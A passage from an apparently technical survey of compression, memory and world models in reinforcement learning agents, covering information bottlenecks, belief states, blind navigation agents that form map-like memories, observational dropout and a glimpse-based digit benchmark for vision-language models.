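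A bottleneck of this kind adds noise, which is a problem in reinforcement learning because the agent's own actions produce its training data. A random disturbance can send a game character into an obstacle and end the episode before the agent sees what comes next. Noise also makes it harder to estimate how good each action was.

Igl and colleagues therefore used the noise selectively. They switched it off while the agent collected experience and while the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, made its estimates. To update the policy, they mixed a gradient computed with noise and one computed without it. The gradient with noise forces the policy to work from an imprecise representation. Without it, the bottleneck would become an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's activations.

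Igl and colleagues tested the method on CoinRun and on Multiroom, a grid world that most earlier methods had failed to solve. The bottleneck and the selective noise each helped, and together they outperformed the previous best results on both tasks. However, the experiments with a moved coin showed that an agent can succeed on standard CoinRun levels without seeking the coin. Igl and colleagues caution that compression does not guarantee robustness when the distribution shifts, but they expect it to help in most tasks because features such as physical laws stay the same.

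*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents with little compression at first, then gradually increased the noise in the encoder so that the policy kept receiving useful feedback from reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the policy worked with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training. It might have worked because the pole still obeyed the same equations and the right response to a leaning pole still had much the same form.

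In tasks with many steps, the penalty can compare each representation with a prediction from the previous representation and action, instead of with a fixed distribution. It then counts only the information the agent failed to predict. If the lamp stays lit in the same direction for three steps, its direction counts as 1 bit at the first step and 0 bits afterwards. The agent can also lower the penalty by choosing actions with predictable results. This may produce steady behaviour that tolerates missing observations, but too strong a penalty could discourage the agent from gathering information it needs, such as by listening for the tiger behind the doors.

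### What the representation should preserve

An agent may need to know much less about its environment to act well than an observer needs to know to describe it. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with a hidden context, such as the mass of a pole, that the agent has to infer from its first few observations and actions. An encoder of those steps is "observation sufficient" if its output preserves everything they reveal about the context. It is "control sufficient" if some policy using that output can get as much reward as the best policy that knows the context.

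Suppose there are eight equally likely contexts, four that call for one way of acting and four that call for another. Identifying the context takes 3 bits, but choosing the right way of acting takes only 1. A bottleneck that preserves information about the context will therefore tend to keep more than the agent needs. One that preserves information about the agent's current actions could keep too little if those actions are still poor. In simulated control tasks with changing physical parameters, the algorithm of Gu and colleagues matched or beat its competitors with fewer samples and kept performing well far outside the training range.

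*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a bound on generalisation error when a policy moves to new tasks without further training. The bound depends on the representation's excess information, meaning information that does not help predict the policy's actions. In the two-door task, an agent that follows the lamp but also stores a random wall pattern carries 1 excess bit. Removing the pattern from its representation reduces the excess to zero.

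A wall-follower that stores only the wall also has zero excess information, because the wall fully determines its action. A compact representation therefore doesn't prove that a policy will transfer. The analysis also proposes measures of how similar two tasks are in their actions, dynamics and rewards, and a diagnostic that compares action distributions within the learned representation. Comparing the training levels with the random-wall levels could reveal the wall-follower's problem, but this requires knowing what the new levels will be like.

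### Bottlenecks in behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy a demonstrator's actions, so the natural target Y is the demonstrated action. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, added a bottleneck to ten robot-control networks. Six learned 14 tasks from CortexBench, one task at a time. The other four learned 40 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark in which the robot follows written instructions.

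The bottleneck raised the average success rate in all 40 combinations of network and task group. One network's average on CortexBench rose from 73.4% to 78.1%. On LIBERO, the simplest network's average rose from 16.8% to 25.7%, and the best network's rose from 48.2% to 53.8%. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the estimated information about the input in the representation fell to a quarter of its original value, while success rose by 7.7 percentage points. The bottleneck penalty worked only within a range of weights, and a weight of about 0.0001 gave the most consistent improvements.

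Many individual gains were smaller than the variation between the three training runs. Bai and colleagues also tuned an extra setting for the bottleneck, the penalty's strength, in each experiment. For CortexBench, they reported each network's most successful checkpoint in testing. These choices may have inflated some of the gains, but their consistency across 40 comparisons suggests that the penalty did help.

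Bai and colleagues suggest that compression helps less in spatial tasks because it can damage information about layout. The best LIBERO network fits this explanation, gaining 3.5 points on spatial tasks and 9.0 on tasks that required distinguishing objects. The simplest network doesn't fit it, because it gained slightly more on spatial tasks (11.7 points) than on tasks with different goals (11.2). In trials with a physical robot arm, the bottleneck usually helped, including with some new combinations of objects and bowls. They acknowledge that they did not test shifts in environment thoroughly.

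### Starting coarse and refining

An agent can use different amounts of compression as it learns. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) starts with a coarse version of a task and refines it as learning proceeds. Rate-distortion theory concerns the fewest bits needed to describe something within a given amount of error. Rosas measures error by how much two state-action pairs differ in their rewards and in the states that follow, so ignoring a difference that affects neither adds no error.

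He proves that the error in the agent's estimate of long-run reward is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified task, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification itself can distort values. More practice on a coarse version reduces only the learning error. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, the agent switches to a finer version. The bound is often loose. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 times the sum of the two errors.

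Rosas tested the rule on three small tasks: navigating rooms (Four Rooms), picking up and delivering a passenger (Taxi), and finding a key before opening a door (DoorKey). The table gives the size of the first adaptive abstraction that produced an optimal policy, as a share of all state-action pairs. The exact abstraction merges only pairs that are interchangeable for planning.

| Task | State-action pairs | Exact abstraction | Adaptive abstraction |
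|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

The adaptive abstractions are smaller because their value estimates can be wrong as long as the best action stays the same. Four Rooms mainly allowed compression of states, while Taxi allowed compression of actions, since picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places. The coarsest abstractions in Taxi lost too much, and performance improved only after considerable refinement. All of these tasks are small enough to list every state, and Rosas leaves agents that learn from sampled experience to future work.

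### Does compression explain generalisation?

Adding a bottleneck can improve generalisation in some tasks, but whether ordinary networks generalise because they compress is a separate question. According to Westphal and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued for this explanation in 2017. In the 2017 account, the network gains information about both its inputs and the correct answers during the first phase of training. In the second phase, it discards information about the inputs that it doesn't need for the answers.

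Saxe and colleagues challenged the idea that compression explains why networks generalise in 2019. They found compression in networks with tanh units, whose output flattens out near −1 and +1, but not in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs through unchanged. The ReLU networks still generalised well.

Goldfeld and colleagues, also in 2019, found a problem with the measurement. An ordinary trained network has no noise, so the mutual information between a continuous input and its representation is theoretically either constant or infinite. For example, dividing every number in a representation by 1,000 loses no information, because multiplying by 1,000 restores the original values. But researchers often estimate mutual information by sorting activations into bins of fixed width. After the division, many values fall into the same bin, and the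 estimate drops. Tanh units produce a similar effect when their outputs cluster near −1 and +1.

This objection affects the interpretation of the behavioural-cloning results, but not the variational bottleneck, whose encoder adds real noise and so carries a finite amount of information. Bai and colleagues penalise the information in a representation that is a deterministic function of its input. They estimate that information by training a second network to distinguish true pairs of inputs and representations from shuffled ones. The estimate is a lower bound, so a smaller value may mean only that the information is harder for the second network to detect. The penalty could still be useful, perhaps by encouraging simpler representations, but its success is weak evidence that the representation contains less information.

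Kawaguchi and colleagues gave compression a firmer theoretical role in 2023. As Bai and colleagues restate their result, the generalisation error is bounded approximately in proportion to

√[(I(X;Z | Y) + I(φ;S)) / n],

where S is the training set, n is its size and φ is the encoder learned from it. The first quantity is the information the representation keeps about the input beyond what the target explains. The second is how much the encoder itself depends on the particular training examples. A network could therefore produce very compact representations and still have a poor bound, if it had memorised which examples to map to which representation.

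The bound is consistent with Saxe and colleagues' finding, because an upper bound on error can be large even when the error is small. Compression can therefore help guarantee generalisation without being necessary for it. The bound also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. It can explain why an agent might do better on new levels from the same generator, but it doesn't apply to levels where the wall pattern is no longer connected to the treasure.

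Westphal and colleagues respond to the dispute by changing what counts as complexity. They focus on synergy, the information that features provide together but not separately. The flash and the later signal in the two-door task are an example. Their measure of synergy is

I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where Xᵢ is one of N features and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Their version of the bottleneck penalises information available from single features or from all features but one. With this measure, they found compression during training for five types of unit, where the standard measure found it only for tanh.

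They also trained image classifiers with between 20 and 110 layers and found that networks with more synergy between image content and random training distortions had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.79. The differences in depth might explain some of this relationship. The finding that a new quantity falls during training also does not show that the original claim about I(X;Z) was right. Synergy is limited as a guide to avoiding shortcuts, because a penalty on information from single features would count against following the lamp as well as following the wall.

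### Acting on a few patches

A bottleneck can also impose a fixed limit rather than a penalty. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent that selects ten small patches of each image and acts only on their positions. They trained it to steer a car around a track seen from above (CarRacing) and to avoid fireballs by moving from side to side (DoomTakeCover).

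The agent first shrinks the screen to 96 × 96 pixels. A 7 × 7 window moves across the image four pixels at a time, producing 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches. Each patch contains 147 numbers, three colour values for each of its 49 pixels. If X is the table of all patches, the agent computes

A = softmax((XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147),

where W_k and W_q are learned tables that reduce each patch to four numbers. The softmax function makes each row of A positive and sum to 1, so each patch in effect distributes one vote among all the patches. The agent adds up the votes and keeps the ten patches with the most.

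The agent then discards the contents of these patches and passes only their coordinates, 20 numbers in total, to a small network with memory, which chooses the action. The coordinates can convey at most about 90 bits per frame, while the shrunken image, with 8 bits for each colour value, takes 221,184 bits. Gradient descent cannot easily handle the abrupt choice of the top ten patches, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary method that tests many sets of parameters and moves towards the more successful ones. The agent had only 3,667 parameters.

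They then changed the scenery without retraining the agents. In the racing game, they changed the colours of the track and grass, added black bars at the sides of the screen, or placed a red blob near the car. In Doom, they raised the walls, changed the floor or added a block of text. The comparison agents include one with a representation trained to reconstruct images. Another has the same network design, but evolution trained every part of it for reward. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

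| Scene | Patch agent | Reconstruction-trained | Reward-trained | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Changed colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black bars | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| Doom, original | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| New floor | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
| Added text | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

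The patch agent lost little in most of the altered scenes. The reconstruction-trained agent also compressed its observations, but its representation had to keep whatever helped redraw the image, including walls and floors. Tang and colleagues suggest that changes to this scenery misled the part of the agent that chose actions. The reward-trained agent's much better results in the scenes with bars and the blob support this explanation, but it did worse when the colours changed. PPO lost only 10 points in the blob scene without patch selection, so a hard bottleneck was not the only way to cope with that change.

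Tang and colleagues chose alterations that left the important objects unchanged, and they acknowledge that these suited an attention-based agent. The agent failed when they added distractions. When they drew a fake lane beside the real one, it crossed over and drove in the fake lane. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped the car while the image patches it had selected were on a cat.

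Replacing the background with random noise reduced the agent's score to −58. Agents trained from the start with this background scored 452 when they selected five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty, but they still selected patches of noise instead of road. Presumably, the positions of these patches showed where the road was not, and more patches outlined the road better. The tight limit on information did not lead the agents to select the most relevant part of the image, and loosening it improved their performance.

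Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, replaced the square patches with proto-objects, which are connected regions of similar colour. Their agent reduces the image to at most eight colours, finds the connected regions and describes each with 11 numbers that cover features such as colour, size and shape. This leaves about 11 to 13 regions per frame instead of 529 patches. The smallest version of the agent has 1,406 parameters and acts on the position of a single region.

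When both agents were trained with the same budget, which was smaller than the one Tang and colleagues had used, this agent scored 910 on CarRacing and the patch agent scored 889. In Doom, the difference between 931 and 959 was not statistically significant. A larger version that selected ten regions reached 1,193. Pinto and Tavares tested the agents on new episodes of the same games, without altered scenery, so these scores do not show whether regions make an agent more robust than patches do.

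The single-region Doom agent ignored the fireballs. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which works because monsters aim at the agent's current position. Pinto and Tavares suspect that the patch agent may have relied on a similar rhythm, even though its selected patches covered the fireballs. If so, the patches it selects would be a misleading guide to how it plays. A direct test would be to change only the fireballs' positions in the agent's input and see whether its movements change.

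## Memory and world models under partial observability

Bottlenecks limit what an agent keeps from each observation. Under partial observability, the observation itself lacks something the agent needs, such as which door hides the tiger or how fast a ball is moving. The agent has to infer it from its past observations and actions, which takes memory and some knowledge of how the environment changes.

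### Belief states

An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far in an episode. The history grows with every step, so the agent needs a summary of it. The belief state b is the standard summary, and b(s) is the probability it gives to state s. When the agent takes action a and then receives observation o′, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / C.

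The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O(o′ | s′) gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and dividing by the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the lamp in the two-door task flashes twice before the agent chooses. Each flash has an independent 10% chance of error. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the treasure is on the left. If the first flash points left, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for left and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for right, so the belief in "left" rises to 0.9. A second left flash gives products of 0.81 and 0.01, which raises the belief to 0.988. If the second flash points right instead, both products are 0.09 and the belief returns to 0.5.

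The transition function T doesn't change the belief here because the treasure stays where it is. If the treasure had a 10% chance of switching sides between the flashes, the belief would fall from 0.9 to 0.82 before the second flash. A second left flash would then raise it to 0.976, while a right flash would lower it to 0.34, because the newer flash is better evidence of where the treasure is now.

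The belief state keeps everything in the history that the agent needs to choose well. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) write that the best expected return after a given history and action depends on the history only through the belief. For example, if the treasure stays put, the agent needs to remember only the number of left flashes minus the number of right ones. This difference re-encodes the belief, so either works equally well as a memory.

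Computing an exact belief requires knowing T and O, and is impractical when there are many states. Most learning agents instead use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. The network computes each new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, and often the last action. The belief update has the same form, so a recurrent network could learn to perform it, although the network is usually trained only to maximize reward or predict it accurately.

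### When the latest observation is not enough

An agent without memory cannot distinguish situations that look the same, like the robot's corridors, and can therefore earn less reward, even in the two-door task. Suppose the agent decides after the second flash and may take a guaranteed 0.8 instead of opening a door. Without memory, it has only the second flash to go on, so it opens the door the lamp points to and earns 0.90 on average. An agent that remembers both flashes earns an average of 0.954 by opening the indicated door when they agree, which happens 82% of the time, and taking the 0.8 when they conflict.

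Under partial observability, an agent without memory can lose much of its reward. Lambrechts and colleagues used a T-Maze in which the first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The agent earns a reward of 4 for finding the treasure, but it can no longer see the clue when it reaches the crossroads. A memoryless policy, even one that chooses at random, finds the treasure at most half the time. To do better, an agent has to remember 1 bit for the whole length of the corridor, which was 50 or 100 steps.

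An agent may also need to remember its own actions. If every stretch of a corridor looks alike, a robot can work out how far it has come only from a record of its moves. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, built a recurrent network that takes action-observation pairs as input. They report that it works well in several partially observable tasks, including Atari games with flickering screens.

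Hausknecht and Stone (2015) created the flickering games in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* by blanking the whole screen with probability 0.5 at each step. They started with the deep Q-network, which estimates the return from each possible action. It normally receives the last four screens together, because a single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Their recurrent version receives one screen at a time and has to combine information from successive screens in its memory.

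In flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent agent averaged 12.1 and the standard agent −9.9, although both had access to the last ten screens. In nine other flickering games, the only statistically significant difference was in Beam Rider, where the standard agent scored 1,686 and the recurrent agent scored 618. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that recurrence has no systematic advantage over a stack of recent screens.

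An agent needs two visible screens to estimate a velocity. If each screen has a 50% chance of being blank, at least two of the last four are visible 69% of the time, and at least two of the last ten are visible 99% of the time. A stack of ten screens therefore nearly always contains what the agent needs, so a longer memory would probably add little.

Recurrence did help when conditions changed after training. Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on nine games with normal screens, then tested them with flickering ones. All the agents lost much of their score, but the recurrent agents kept a larger share at every level of flickering. In Pong, a recurrent agent trained on flickering screens also played almost perfectly once every screen was visible.

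### Beliefs inside trained networks

The belief is enough for acting well, so a network that acts well might come to represent it. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this in environments where they could compute the belief. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate returns and, at intervals during training, estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the belief. As in the behavioural-cloning experiments, a second network produced the estimate, which is a lower bound.

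In the 50-step T-Maze, the belief under the best policy contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, and the best networks captured an estimated 6.5 of those bits. Return and this mutual information rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. Networks that learned the task poorly, especially the LSTM, also captured less information about the belief. In four other versions and tasks, including a hike over mountainous terrain where the agent senses only a noisy altitude, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60.

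No network with less than 5 bits of information reached the maximum return in the 50-step maze. But only 1 of the 6.67 bits is about which side the treasure is on, and the other 5.67 are about the agent's position in the maze. A high total therefore does not show that the network has kept the bit that decides its success. The correlations also do not show that either the policy or the memory improved the other, because practice could improve both.

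A further experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues gives better evidence that agents learn to remember what is relevant to reward. They gave the agent additional noisy readings of variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the hidden state carried more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

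Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, found a similar effect in networks that only predict reward. They modelled two tasks that other researchers had given to mice, in which an odour comes 1.2 to 2.8 seconds before a drink. In the second task, no drink follows on 10% of trials, so the right expectation changes as time passes. The chance that a drink is coming is 0.9 just after the odour, but 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82 if half of the drinks would have arrived by now and none has.

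The networks had 50 units and learned to predict a single number, the expected future reward. Hennig and colleagues fitted a linear map from the units to the full belief over 25 states. It explained 61% of the variance in beliefs in the first task and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training. The untrained networks' scores show how much a random recurrent network already preserves about its recent inputs.

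The belief-like representation appeared only when the network was large enough. Smaller networks could predict reward just as well without it, and so could some untrained networks with a trained output layer. So a network can solve a partially observable task without representing a full belief, as long as it retains enough information to predict the quantity the task requires.

### Navigating without sight

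Removing other sources of information might force an agent to build a rich memory if its task needs one. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to travel to a given point in detailed virtual copies of real houses. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It observed only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It had no camera or sense of touch, and its network had no component designed for mapping.

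In houses they had never entered, the agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of episodes. The table also gives path efficiency, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failures counted as zero. The Bug algorithm heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets. This version received the better turning direction at each wall from an outside source.

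| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm with help | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agents spent most of their time close to walls. They could locate a wall only by bumping into it, and they could infer a collision when a forward move changed their position less than it should have. A linear probe on the agent's memory could tell collisions from other moves with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

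Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. The agent used these coordinates to memorise the shortest paths and never learned to follow walls. It succeeded in 100% of training episodes and 0% of episodes in new houses. In the main experiment, the researchers measured position from a new starting point in each episode, so the agent could not look up a memorised route. The coordinates were exact, but the agent did not know how they lined up with the house, as with the lamp whose colours swap at random.

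To find out how much of the past the agents used, the researchers cleared the network's memory before each action and let it process only the last k observations. With k = 1, success fell to almost zero. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, a span in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Agents trained with a limit of 256 steps, the largest the researchers could manage, also did worse than the unlimited agent, which suggests that short memories did not hurt performance just because they were unfamiliar to a network trained without a limit.

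In one experiment, researchers had a blind agent travel from a starting point S to a target T, then copied its final hidden state into a second blind agent at S. The second agent had been trained to use such memories but had never been in the house. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. It followed walls much less and cut out detours, sometimes crossing places the first agent had not visited. The copied memory was just as useful for going from T back to S.

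Two controls show how much of this gain came from the memory. Some second agents received a memory of all zeros, and others received the hidden state of an untrained network that had been taken along the same route. Second agents given the first agent's memory beat both groups by 13 percentage points of path efficiency. About 9 of the 22 points between the first agent and the second must therefore come from something else, such as differences in training, but the other 13 are strong evidence that the first agent had stored something about the layout of the house.

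Wijmans and colleagues next trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained agent. When the agent had walked along one wall, the drawing often included a parallel wall on the other side, as in a corridor. The drawing network could have learned from its training data that houses have corridors, so some of the plan may not have come from the memory.

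What the agents remembered depended on their goal. Another set of networks predicted the agent's past positions from its current memory, and made larger errors for positions on detours, where the agent had gone round a loop and come back. The detours were of no further use for reaching the goal, and the agent's memory contained little about them. This also helps explain why the second agent, which received that memory, took shortcuts.

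The researchers also looked for floor plans in the memories of agents with depth cameras, but found no conclusive evidence of them. They suggest that mapping emerges only when the task has no easier solution. A sighted agent can see a doorway when it gets there, so it may have less need to remember it. If this is right, agents formed richer memories when they had poorer observations. But failing to decode a map is weak evidence that the memory doesn't contain one, and the agents all worked in houses, where walls are regular and movement is on one level.

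### Observational dropout

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) hid the agent's entire observation at random steps, a method they call observational dropout. Blind agents, by contrast, lack only some kinds of information, but lack them throughout. At each step, the agent sees the real environment with probability p, the peek probability. Otherwise, a second network, the world model, produces a substitute from the previous observation and action. If several steps pass without a peek, the model works from its own earlier output, and errors can build up until the next peek corrects them.

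World models usually learn by reducing their error in predicting the next observation. Freeman and colleagues instead trained the policy and the model together to maximize only reward, so the model had to produce whatever substitute observations helped the policy. Any ability to predict the environment would be a by-product.

They first showed that a policy may need very little from its model. If we ignore the cart, the angle θ of an almost upright pole obeys θ″ = aθ − bu, where u is the controller's push and a and b depend on the pole. A controller that sets u = kθ + dθ′ keeps the pole up whenever bk > a and bd > 0. If the real values are a = 10 and b = 2, any k above 5 works. A designer who wrongly believes that a = 30 and b = 3 would choose a k above 10, such as 12, which also balances the real pole.

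Freeman and colleagues also found that, for the usual task of balancing a pole on a cart, they could pick a model at random, work out a controller for it, and often use that controller successfully on the real system. The model could be wrong about nearly everything, as long as its errors didn't make the controller fail. A model that reversed the effect of a push, for example, would lead to a controller that knocks the pole over.

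Swinging the pole up from a hanging position is harder because the agent has to put energy into the pole and then take it out near the top. With p = 10%, or one real observation every ten steps on average, agents still learned to swing up the pole and balance it most of the time. With p = 5%, they solved the task about half the time.

The researchers tested what the models had learned by training new policies entirely inside them and then moving these policies to the real task. The best results came from models that had developed with p between about 3% and 5%. Policies trained in these models could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly before it fell. In one model, the pole wrongly came to rest at a tilt. This error mattered little to the agent the model had developed with, because balancing is easy and an occasional peek is enough to correct the error. When peeks were frequent,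 the agent could do the task without a good model and did not develop one.

For comparison, Freeman and colleagues trained a conventional model of the same size to predict the next observation. Policies learned from it were worse than those learned from the best model trained only for reward, but this gap disappeared when the conventional model was ten times as wide. Training for reward may therefore have helped mainly by making a small network use its capacity for the parts of the dynamics that matter for the task.

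In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, agents with a convolutional model consistently scored higher than agents with a fully connected one, even though the convolutional model had only 1,201 parameters and the fully connected model had 10,650. When the agent moves right, everything in its view should shift one cell to the left. A convolutional network can represent this shift with very few parameters because it applies the same small rule at every position, while a fully connected network has to learn the shift separately for every cell.

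A typical convolutional model predicted well only for moves down and to the right, but that was enough for the agent to do well. The fully connected models made no recognisable predictions, yet their agents scored almost as highly. Freeman and colleagues compare these models to the hidden state of a recurrent network, where the policy learns to use numbers that have no obvious meaning to an observer.

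Rare peeking worked best in the pole task, but not in every task. In the grid world, a peek probability (p) near 50% was most likely to produce accurate models. In a car-racing game, agents could still drive with 70% of the frames hidden, and the models' internal features were most useful on average when p was around 40%. The track is random, so an agent that rarely looks cannot know which way the next bend goes. There seems to be a middle range, which depends on the task, where the agent needs its model but still sees enough to keep it accurate.

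Later work has combined dropout with models that do learn to predict. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, hid randomly chosen sensors while training DreamerV3, an agent that learns its policy inside a world model. The model produces two distributions over the current situation, one based on the history alone and one that also uses the new observation. The KL divergence between them measures surprise. When a sensor's readings cause too much surprise, the agent drops that sensor and acts on the others. An agent with only one sensor can reject the reading and use the model's prediction instead.

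In simulated driving with up to five faulty sensors, the method kept rewards higher than the competing methods did. When the fault was one particular kind of random noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on that noise. The method needs some reliable input for comparison, and at least one sensor remained intact in all of these tests.

Discarding surprising observations is also risky, because some of them are correct. In the two-door task, after two left flashes, the chance of a right flash is only 11%. If one occurs, the agent should lower its belief in "left" from 0.988 to 0.9. An agent that rejected the flash as a fault would stay at 0.988, and if it kept rejecting right flashes, it could never discover that it was wrong.

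### Maps and collections of cues

An agent can navigate, balance a pole or predict reward with a memory that falls well short of describing its environment. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" to mean a spatial representation that makes intelligent navigation possible, including shortcuts. This definition suggests distinguishing a map from a collection of useful cues by whether the memory is still useful when the task changes.

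Suppose one agent in the two-door task remembers its belief, and another remembers only which door currently looks better. They do equally well as long as they have to open a door. If someone then offers them a sure 0.8, only the first agent's memory contains what it needs to decide, because the second agent's memory is the same whether its belief was 0.988 or 0.51. Retraining the part of the network that chooses actions could not recover the lost information.

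By this standard, the blind agents had something like a map. Their memories helped with the return journey and with paths that no agent had taken, neither of which the first agent had needed. The map was incomplete, since the agents would probably have done badly at a task that required returning to a place on a detour. The grid-world model that predicts in only two directions is closer to a set of cues, and a random model for balancing a pole is hardly a model of the pole.

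Decoding a map from a memory is harder to interpret than using the map, because the probe that decodes it may compute part of it. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) studies this in FloWM, a world model that stores its observations in a grid of cells laid out like the floor of a room. Coloured blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls. The model receives frames for 70 steps, then must track the blocks for another 70 without new frames.

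McMillen and Yilmaz used two probes to find blocks that would be outside the camera's view. The first applied a linear rule to one cell of the memory grid at a time, so it could find a block only if the memory had stored it in the correct cell. It found 66% of the blocks. The second could use the whole grid and found 89%. It had 7 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself. For blocks within the camera's view, the probes found 96% and 97%.

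The extra 23 points could mean that the memory stores the positions in a more scattered form, or that the larger probe has learned to infer where the blocks went. The probes differ in both input size and complexity, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. The same doubt applies to the floor plans decoded from the blind agents' memories, though the transplant does not depend on decoding a plan.

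The researchers then made the blocks move diagonally. FloWM keeps five copies of its grid, one for still blocks and one for each direction along the two axes, and shifts each copy to match. The released model found 4% of the blocks that were out of view, and 11% after further training on the new motion. A simple tracker that stored each block's position and velocity as numbers found 93% without any change.

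The tracker had a large advantage because the simulator gave it each block's identity and nearly exact position, while FloWM had to work from images. The tracker also failed when the new motion broke its assumptions. When it allowed only speeds of 0 and 1 cell per step along each axis, it found only 5% of blocks that moved at speed 2. Once the researchers added that speed, it found 94%. A memory can therefore seem to map moving objects accurately but still depend on assumptions that hold only for the motion it was built for.

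In this sense, a memory is more map-like when it supports a wider range of tasks. Similarly, theorems that capable agents must contain world models assume that the agent succeeds at many goals.

### Assembling a picture from glimpses

Language models that accept images face a similar problem when they can see only part of a scene at once. They usually have not been trained on the task, and their memory is the text and images of the session so far. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models on handwritten digits, which most of them recognise easily. The model sees a 64 × 64 window on a 224 × 224 image, about 8% of the area, and can move the window in four directions before answering. A harder version places two digits side by side.

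The table gives the accuracy of six of the models over 100 images. Each could look back at all its earlier glimpses and comments.

| Model | Whole image, one digit | Glimpses, one digit | Glimpses, two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98% | 75% | 47% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 99% | 53% | 18% |
| Claude-5-Fable | 95% | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 89% | 29% | 0% |
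| GLM-4.6V | 91% | 13% | 0% |

Some models stopped too soon. GPT-5.6-Sol answered after about 6 steps on average, although it had 36 available for a single digit. In 1,600 attempts at the two-digit task where models had to rely on written notes, 323 answers contained only one digit. In 238 of these, the model had never seen any part of the other digit.

Even when models had seen more than 75% of both digits, they named both correctly only 26% of the time. To test whether the glimpses contained enough information, Toh and colleagues pasted them in their correct positions on a blank canvas and asked the same model to answer again. For Claude-5-Opus working from notes, accuracy rose from 41% to 76% with one digit and from 13% to 67% with two. So in many cases the model had seen enough to identify the digits but had failed to combine the glimpses.

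The best form of memory varied by model. Gemini-3.7-Flash recognised 65% of single digits when it kept its past glimpses and a log of its moves, but 54% when it had only written notes. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview did better with notes, recognising 56% compared with 38% when it kept the glimpses and log. Asking models to also record coordinates helped some and hindered others. In principle, the past glimpses contain everything that accurate notes would, so the gains from notes show again that the form of information can matter as much as the amount.

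The models also often kept a wrong digit once they had written it down, despite later evidence against it. Toh and colleagues examined 39 failures by Gemini-3.7-Flash and found that the model had recorded a wrong digit early in 17 of them and kept it through to the final answer in 15. A Bayesian agent would weigh the later glimpses just as it weighs a second flash that contradicts the first. A note such as "this is a 7" omits how uncertain the model was, so at the next step there is no record of confidence to weigh the new evidence against.

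### Unseen levels as hidden information

All these agents had incomplete current observations. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent can face partial observability even when it sees the full state, because limited training leaves it unsure how new levels work.

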